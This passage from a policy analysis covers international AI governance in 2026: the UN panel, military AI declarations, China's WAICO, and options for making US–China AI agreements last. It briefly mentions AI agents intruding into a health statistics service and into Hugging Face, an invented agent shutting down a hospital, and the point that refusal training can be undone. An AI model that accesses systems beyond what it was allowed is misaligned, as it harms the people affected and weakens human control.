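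The American objection is a serious argument against a UN regulator, but a much weaker one against a panel that has no power to regulate anyone. A voter who dislikes an American AI law can vote against the people who passed it, but can't vote against a UN body, and many of the governments that would help run one do not answer to voters at all. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, even declined to recommend policies in their first report because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The objection makes more sense as an attempt to stop a process early than as a response to what the panel does.

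The United States has taken part in the UN process. It sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to the first global dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that 170 countries sent representatives. In a private discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues, some participants called the meeting the first real chance for developing countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

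Interest in the subject has grown even as American support has fallen. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also asked the Security Council for international safety standards, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted common tests and international reports of serious incidents. The US government had just ruled out roughly what the two companies were requesting.

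### Military AI

The Biden administration put more work into military AI than into most other subjects. In 2023 it published a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and persuaded other governments to endorse it. Governments that endorsed it promised, among other things, to have senior officials oversee important systems, to test them, and to be able to switch off a system that behaved in unintended ways. They began meeting in March 2024 to work out how to apply the declaration, and by late that year 58 countries had endorsed it.

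The Netherlands and South Korea ran a parallel series of conferences, called REAIM, which was open to governments that would not sign an American text.

| Text | Date | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| American political declaration | November 2023 | 58 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
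| Principles, A Coruña, Spain | February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries attending | No | No |

The Trump administration has given the American declaration little visible support, and the standard count of endorsing countries is still 58. At the UN, the United States supported resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against one, as did Russia and North Korea. That resolution passed in committee by 156 to 5.

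Endorsements fell from about 60 at previous meetings to 35 in A Coruña. Britain, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea endorsed the principles, which covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The United States refused, but that directly accounts for only one lost endorsement. Other governments may have been reluctant to accept limits that neither the United States nor China would accept. The Dutch defence minister compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma. The text was also more specific than the earlier ones, and specific promises usually attract fewer signatures.

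On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security that replaced Biden's. Tanner and colleagues report that it required the Pentagon to revise its rule on autonomous weapons within 90 days and to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. An ally that endorsed the 2023 declaration because it matched American practice now has to check whether the two still match.

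The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted to go much further than any of these texts. At the Security Council in September 2025, he called for a binding ban by 2026 on lethal weapons that operate without human control, according to the UN record. In Geneva in July 2026, he again called for controls. China has seldom had to refuse such a ban openly because American opposition has drawn most of the attention.

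### What China offered

China had a programme ready before Trump returned to office. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for respect for each country's sovereignty and a larger role for developing countries. But in 2024 the United States was making similar offers in the same UN meetings, and China's proposals did not stand out.

On 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance in Shanghai. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The timing invited comparison between the Chinese plan, which emphasized sharing, and the American focus on winning. Just Security noted that Beijing had issued its plan through a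 conference instead of as a government directive, and considered it more useful as a sign of where Chinese policy was heading than as a set of instructions.

Xi promoted WAICO himself at the APEC summit in South Korea that November. Trump had flown home after their meeting in Busan, so no American of equal rank was there to respond.

Twenty-nine governments signed the agreement to establish a global AI cooperation body in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. No country had announced before that day that it would join, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. More signed over the next month, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, and by 12 August the Chinese foreign minister put the total at 38.

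The agreement covers only civilian AI. It gives every member one vote in a council that is supposed to decide by consensus but can otherwise act by a two-thirds majority. In *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), an analysis of the text for the newspaper Kommersant, the Russian specialist Anna Sytnik points out that equal votes do not guarantee equal influence over the council's agenda. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the Chinese government holds the treaty. Members can settle disputes only by talking. The agreement lets companies and individuals donate money and sets no limit on how much each can give.

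WAICO's first priority is training and access to technology, followed by matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places. The offer suits governments' priorities. In the consultations before the UN dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The Biden administration had tried to get other countries to focus on the dangers of frontier AI, but most governments don't have frontier AI and want it.

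China made similar proposals elsewhere in 2026. At a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform, according to The Daily Jagran (2026). As host of APEC that year, China organized meetings on AI training and the use of data. Xi urged APEC leaders in November to cooperate more closely on AI, but gave no details.

Beijing has insisted throughout that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. It kept this position after agreeing to the new dialogue with Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The position carries little risk for China because developing countries, which hold a majority in the General Assembly, often vote with China, and the Assembly cannot bind Chinese laboratories. The Security Council can make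 binding decisions, but China has a veto there.

### Trump's answer in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump told APEC leaders at a meeting chaired by Xi that the United States opposed "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". He added, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly" (Anews, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). The day before, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*).

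Trump and Xi differed more over who should supply AI to the rest of the world, and on what terms, than over global regulation. At the Security Council in September, China's ambassador had complained of an "us-versus-them clique" in technology and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries, according to FinanzNachrichten's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Trump's words sounded like a rejection of Xi's programme, but Xi was not proposing a global regulator. WAICO cannot inspect models or stop companies from releasing them.

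The clique he apparently had in mind was growing. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, the American initiative on chip and mineral supply. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology, as Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports. Jacob Helberg of the State Department said in June that Washington was still talking to allies about coordinating against some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Trump's officials, then, still wanted to work with groups of countries, but ones that the United States could choose and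 that would buy or supply its technology.

### Has China gained influence?

China can point to a treaty-based organization that did not exist when Trump took office. Its members include the G20 countries Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, and Guterres attended the signing. A Chinese estimate cited by SESEC puts the members at nearly half of the world's population. The group is large, but ordinary population figures suggest a share of about 40%, and China accounts for more than a third of that.

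American conduct helped. The signing came five weeks after the US government cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. A government that has downloaded an open Chinese model does not need such reassurance. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought China had done more for other countries through these free models than through diplomacy.

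The Business Times' *Waico* argues that WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, could shape how the world uses AI without any formal authority over it. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and then builds its tax system on one will probably find Chinese technical standards the easiest to adopt. If China gains influence this way, counting signatures in 2026 would miss most of it.

But the membership gives good reasons for doubt. No G7 or EU country has joined. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya belong to WAICO. Many of the other members, such as Belarus, Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, already had close ties with Beijing. Participants in the Brookings discussion noticed that few senior figures came to sign and thought the event was mainly for show. Brazil sent its minister for public-service management, according to a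 caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026).

Ratification has also been slower than signing. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 signatories to ratify, and did so only in November. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Клерк.ру. Even if the other members received all 5,000 training places, each would get about 135 on average.

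Several members have joined without choosing a side. Kenya helped found both WAICO and the network of safety institutes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Singapore, which is in Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation in late summer, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in Pax Silica if they join the rival Chinese system. If Washington carries out that threat, Kazakhstan will probably be the first to have to choose, and some countries now in both camps could end up in China's by default.

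The UN vote of February 2026 is also weaker evidence of a shift towards China than it looks. European and Asian governments voted for the panel because they had agreed to create it in 2024, when the United States had agreed too. The United States changed its position between the two decisions, while these governments kept theirs and so ended up in the majority with China.

China has also not led on issues where leading would have limited its own choices. It did not join the Seoul ministerial statement or the last two REAIM texts, and it kept military AI out of WAICO. It has gained influence among governments that want cheap models and trained staff, but there is little sign that other countries now look to it for leadership on testing frontier models or keeping humans in control of weapons.

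American allies have mostly turned to one another. Britain coordinates the testing network and plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. France brought frontier risk to the Security Council, and Spain hosted the military conference that Washington declined to endorse. These governments can keep the meetings going and improve the tests. They have much less to offer on the models themselves, because the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China holds about 15%, according to the UN panel's estimates.

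## Can AI agreements be made to outlast an administration?

Negotiators cannot stop a later American president from abandoning a political commitment, but they can choose promises that a successor would have little reason to drop, or arrange for other governments to get some warning before one lapses. They can also put part of the work outside the president's control. Most proposals address one source of distrust but leave another.

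### An exchange with nothing to break

MacCarthy and Schonander want the US–China dialogue on AI to be a regular exchange between technical experts in government, with no bargaining. Each side would describe how it tests models and limits the dangers it finds, and neither would make a safeguard conditional on the other adopting it. They would start with three risks: help with cyberattacks; help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; and unreliable output that could badly damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls and Chinese access to American models. They would also not press China to give up open models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold it back.

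Their example is the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. They think the United States and China negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons. A new American president could not cheat China under such an arrangement, because China would have given up nothing in return for an American promise.

The two countries have enough common ground on AI to fill the meetings' agendas. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from both, in the original languages, and found areas of strong or moderate overlap in how they describe AI's risks and propose to govern it.

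But an exchange of this kind is easy to stop, and Biden's version lapsed without anyone breaking a promise. In ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, a veteran American diplomat recalls that in earlier talks the two sides ended up airing grievances, or the talks stalled over unrelated disputes. Experts would hold back some of their most useful material, since a good test for dangerous hacking ability partly describes that ability. The exchange would survive a change of president only if the officials who run it found it useful enough to defend to their new superiors.

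### Talking without signing

The R Street Institute also favours dialogue but opposes any formal limit on AI, because a government could break one without anyone noticing. It cites two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage until Japan left and built freely, while the other members had planned their navies around the limits. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly built one of the largest programmes in history. R Street thinks cheating would be even easier with AI, because nobody can measure a model's ability by counting its parameters (the numbers that make it up), and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that violates it.

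Both cases are weaker evidence than R Street suggests. Japan gave notice in December 1934, but the treaty's two-year notice period kept the limits in force until the end of 1936, so Japan's rivals had time to react. President Nixon had already ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, so the 1972 convention, which had no inspections, did not disarm the United States. The Soviet case is a good argument against a limit that nobody can check, but not against a promise that neither side would gain by breaking.

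R Street worries that China would cheat on an agreement, while Chinese officials have more reason to worry that the United States would openly withdraw, as it did in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences. If the two countries sign nothing, there is no agreement to violate or leave. But the next administration is also free to end the talks, and talks without a written agreement did lapse for sixteen months after Trump returned.

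### Disclosure and verification

Verification lets a government rely on what it can see instead of on a president's word. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) suggested a modest form of it, in which the two countries could notify each other of major training runs and new military AI systems. Ruhl based this on a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which included warnings of planned missile launches. On the American side, the information would have come from the reporting duty in Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked less than eight months after Ruhl wrote. A disclosure agreement between governments can therefore last only as long as the domestic rules that supply the information.

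A limit on AI development would require much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a scheme based on computing power:

- Governments ban training runs above a set amount of computing power.
- They move large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor.
- They track new chips from the factory.
- They restrict research that would make the limit useless.
- Rival governments check that all this is happening.

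Chips are a fairly close equivalent of naval tonnage for AI, though R Street argues that none exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

But this measure goes out of date. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over a four-year presidential term, the lowest estimate gives a factor of 3⁴ = 81, and the highest almost 13 million. If governments never lowered the cap, even at the lowest rate a developer could legally train a model by the end of the term that would have needed 81 times the permitted computing power at the start.

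Hidden systems are another problem. Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to know both what the declared AI systems can do and that no undeclared ones exist. Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A finished model is easy to conceal because it can run on a few chips and its files take up about a terabyte, so no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

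Inspections would not bind a new president either, because the president could send the inspectors home. But other governments would notice at once and could respond. Barnett classes a refusal to allow inspections as reversible, but progress in training methods as almost impossible to undo. A president who puts off verification for four years would therefore leave the next one with a harder job.

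### Costly acts of restraint

Some Chinese distrust is about what the United States would do if AI made it overwhelmingly powerful. Patell and Guest examine how Washington could show in advance that it would not use such power to threaten another country's survival. Its assurances could fail even without a change of president, because gaining power may change what a government wants. They warn that diplomatic assurances "may imperfectly predict the behavior of a state that has acquired overwhelming power".

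Many ordinary costly signals would fail here. An aggressive government would pay a large sum to look peaceful if this stopped its rivals from attacking before it gained the advantage, and it would gain more from the delay than a peaceful government would. Rivals could therefore learn very little from the size of the payment.

One of their more promising ideas is an escrow, in which the United States would deposit assets that it would lose if it broke its promise. The escrow wouldn't depend on voters caring about a promise to a foreign rival, and each new president would inherit the deposit. If the deposit were worth $500 billion, a president who valued the advantage of breaking the promise at $300 billion would keep the promise, but one who valued that advantage at $5 trillion would break it. Congress would presumably have to approve the money, and it has never funded anything similar.

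Patell and Guest also consider making the forbidden act impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate another country's sovereignty. Developers cannot yet train models to refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's files can cheaply undo that training. A system could also help build a successor without the restriction. If engineers did find a way to make a model's rules permanent, they could make a bad rule permanent too.

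Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. Beijing doesn't know whether the United States will ever gain such an advantage, so several partial measures together might reassure it enough. They add that continuing diplomacy helps when a government's aims may change, because officials can renew their assurances. Trump's officials renewed Obama's agreement with China on commercial hacking, but it still failed when relations collapsed.

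### Agreeing in advance how to leave

Exit terms can make a departure slower and more predictable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training signed by NATO's members and China. It would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, any signatory could leave earlier on four months' notice.

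Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. The period is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86.

Whether a five-year agreement outlasts an administration depends more on its notice period than on its term. A deal signed in January 2027 would run until January 2032, but a president who took office in January 2029 could give notice on the first day, citing extraordinary circumstances, and the United States would be out by late May. Treaties with such clauses usually let the departing government judge what counts as extraordinary, though other governments may dispute its judgment, as many did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

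The Paris Agreement shows how much a longer withdrawal process can delay an exit. Members could not give notice of withdrawal during the agreement's first three years, and then had to wait another year after giving notice. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost. The United States rejoined under Biden 107 days later. By Trump's second term the three-year bar had expired, so he had to give only a year's notice to withdraw again.

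The earlier example of a five-year deal can show the value of a notice period. A foreign government gives up 3 in return for a benefit of 1 a year. The president has one year left in office, and there is an even chance that the successor keeps the deal. The table shows the government's expected gain under different terms, assuming that a hostile successor gives notice immediately.

| Terms of the deal | Expected gain |
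|---|---|
| Pays 3 at the start, no notice period | 0 |
| Pays 3 at the start, four months' notice | 0.17 |
| Pays 3 at the start, one year's notice | 0.5 |
| Pays 0.6 a year and stops when the United States leaves | 1.2 |

Instalments work best because the foreign government stops contributing when the benefit stops. It can expect the deal to last 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 years, with a gain of 0.4 in each. Governments cannot always contribute in instalments, since they cannot take back a secret after sharing it. But two countries could exchange testing methods one subject at a time, so that neither had ever given much more than the other.

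A fixed end date also has drawbacks. Finke warns that developers could prepare to expand as soon as the cap expired, and that everyone with a stake would lobby over its renewal.

### What could Congress lock in?

A law passed by Congress would bind Trump's successor, from either party, until a later Congress repealed it. Democrats control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills, and they lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The annual defence bill would be a good place for such a law, because presidents are reluctant to veto it. Trump did veto one in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

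Congress has used annual defense bills to restrain later presidents before. The bill Biden signed in December 2023 forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested this restriction. The next year's bill, which became law five weeks after the Lima summit, included a statement that AI should not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The statement carries no penalty, but it doesn't depend on China or on any president repeating the Lima promise.

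The most useful law for talks with China would probably be a domestic one. Congress could require AI developers to report serious incidents, and give CAISI, the government's testing centre, a legal mandate and its own budget. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require the major companies to report. A new president could enforce such a law weakly but could not revoke it on the first day, the way Trump revoked Biden's order.

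A law ordering an unwilling president to talk to China would probably not work, since Congress has had trouble even stopping such talks. In 2011 it barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral dealings with China. The Justice Department concluded that the ban could not constitutionally apply to diplomacy, and the office took part in talks with Chinese officials despite the ban. Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the talks. No court ruled on the dispute.

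Congress could also limit what future presidents can offer China in negotiations. MacCarthy and Schonander note that some members want to legislate tough new limits on chip sales to China and on the use of American technology in overseas data centres. A president can relax a Commerce Department rule, but would need Congress to relax a limit set by law. If those limits became law, Beijing would face a stricter but more predictable American policy.

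Some Democrats want to restrain American companies as well. After the Shenzhen summit, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. Such a law has little chance while Trump is president, but it would be a very costly signal because it would slow American laboratories without requiring anything from China.

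### Unofficial talks between official ones

Unofficial dialogues can continue when governments aren't speaking, because they don't need a president's approval. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their statement, as quoted by Ruhl, warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". No public record shows that the US or Chinese government adopted the list.

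The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has a better claim to influence. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits it with helping to prepare the 2024 Geneva talks. The dialogue continued after the official talks stopped. In September 2026, shortly before the Washington summit, two of its participants published proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents.

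The newspaper reported that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but that neither government had endorsed these proposals. Days later the two governments agreed on an incident channel, although not specifically a military one. The dialogue may have influenced that agreement, but the timing is weak evidence because Ruhl had publicly proposed an AI hotline more than two years earlier.

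Other contacts were more private. Before the May 2026 summit, Steven Kelly and Mark Beall traveled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss the loss of human control over AI, a trip they describe in *Ahead of Beijing*. Kelly had worked at the National Security Council and Beall at the Pentagon, so both could take what they heard back to former colleagues. They write of testing frameworks and building relationships, but do not claim that officials adopted their ideas.

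In late April 2026 Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, told an audience at the US Capitol that the two countries had a "mutual interest" in AI safety, according to *MAD problem*. Xue could presumably report the reaction to officials in Beijing. Ideas are most likely to reach governments through people with this kind of access, but these exchanges leave almost no public record.

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) consider such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks. The dialogues are less useful for making an agreement last. Participants can maintain relationships and preserve draft wording through a change of president, but a new administration may distrust Americans who served the last one. Sullivan has written that there is "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement".

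### When Beijing did not answer the phone

The incident channel has a discouraging precedent. The United States and China set up a hotline in 1998, under President Clinton, but China did not answer American calls on it in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Calls went unanswered again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan on 1 April 2001, ten weeks after George W. Bush became president. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days after their plane landed on the island.

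In 2008 the United States and China added a military line, the Defense Telephone Link. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that China left it unused in 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and again in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. A call requires 48 hours' notice, which would be far too slow for a fast-moving cyberattack.

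Beijing uses direct contact when it wants to. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) said China typically prefers private, bilateral communication when it is genuinely worried about escalation. In 2020 China feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, reportedly used the military line to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The line was therefore useful then, when China was unsure what the president might do.

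China left calls unanswered during sudden disputes when it wanted to show displeasure or had not yet decided what to say. An American government that kept every promise of its predecessor would still face this problem. Written messages might help, because a duty officer can accept one without waiting for the leadership to agree to a conversation. The United States and the Soviet Union chose this method in 1987 for their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notifications around the clock.

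### What counts as an incident?

As of 17 November, the two governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Lonergan notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that the channel also has no means of enforcement or verification. She classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

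The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that the threshold in the original American proposal was a possible threat to national security. Outside experts have suggested more specific thresholds. Elmgren and Koh would include any sudden AI failure, misuse or compromise that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies these thresholds to two events from 2026 and two invented ones.

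| Event | Elmgren and Koh | Triolo | Chan |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters closed parts of an Australian health statistics service | No | No, because it happened in a third country | No |
| Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models break into the AI platform Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| An American company's agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
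| Thieves steal a frontier model and spread copies worldwide | Yes | Only if an AI agent broke in | Not until someone causes harm with it |

Triolo's threshold would produce far more alerts. That could keep the channel active, but American officials might dislike telling Beijing about every embarrassing failure at an American company. A high threshold would be easier to accept, but the channel might then go unused for years.

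Elmgren and Koh would exclude attacks that investigators have clearly traced to a government. This is a sensible general rule, but when an intrusion begins, the victim often cannot tell an accident from an attack, so the channel should accept a warning before anyone has established who was responsible. Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models, which does not settle who should call when a criminal gang in a third country uses an open Chinese model.

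### Who answers, and what must they disclose?

Bessent and He Lifeng are unlikely to answer an overnight alert themselves. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine parts of the American government with a role in frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model testing, release decisions or risk talks with other countries. It describes a similar division of authority in China.

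Elmgren and Koh would have the State Department, which already runs the US Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, run the American end with technical help from CAISI. In China, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are often the first to be disrupted when relations worsen. But an AI accident might look like a military attack, so the civilian office would need a fast connection to the armed forces.

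The person on duty would also depend on what private companies had told the government. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that nuclear notifications work because governments own the missiles they report on, whereas some of this year's AI intrusions came to light only because companies disclosed them, in some cases months later. Al-Sayed considers a channel pointless without regulation that makes companies answerable to the government. That slightly overstates the case, since a company might volunteer the facts in an emergency, but Washington could not promise Beijing that the company would.

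The proposal *Incident reporting* lists what a government could send within 48 hours: a description of the model, the type of failure, whether engineers have contained it, its effects, and the planned follow-up. That list would suit an investigation, but if leaders had only minutes to decide whether they were under attack, the first message would have to be much shorter. In it, the government could name the affected systems, state that it did not order the intrusion, and say whether anyone can stop it.

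Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government could launch a deliberate attack and call it an accident. Patell and Guest mention research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. Those researchers might well doubt that a company's agent had acted without official knowledge. Technical records would make the explanation more convincing, but they might also reveal how the model works or which systems are vulnerable. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two governments protect such information.

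### Keeping the channel in use after January 2029

Bessent will probably leave office by January 2029, when Trump's term ends. He Lifeng may have left by then too, because the Chinese Communist Party will choose its next leadership in late 2027 and a new government will follow in March 2028. A channel that depends on these two men could disappear without either country deciding to close it. It would be more likely to last if it had career officials with their own budget.

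The closest US-China model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers discuss how to avoid accidents at sea. It has outlasted five changes of American president. China cancelled a meeting in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but the talks resumed in 2024. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, attribute the success of such arrangements to regular meetings, a narrow subject and practical value for both sides. They propose a similar body for AI that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for alerts and review incidents.

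Officials who exchange routine messages every month will notice quickly if the other side stops replying. They could send test alerts, update contact details and discuss minor incidents that are already public. A new administration would then inherit regular contact as well as the written commitment in a fact sheet.

Elmgren and Koh recommend formally recognizing the incident channel and setting terms for its renewal. The renewal date should not fall close to an inauguration. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Biden took office. He and President Putin extended it two days before it expired. If the incident channel came up for renewal in mid-2030, a president who took office in January 2029 would have about 18 months to see whether it worked. The two governments could also schedule a test alert for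 February 2029, so the new American team would learn in its first weeks whether anyone in Beijing replies.
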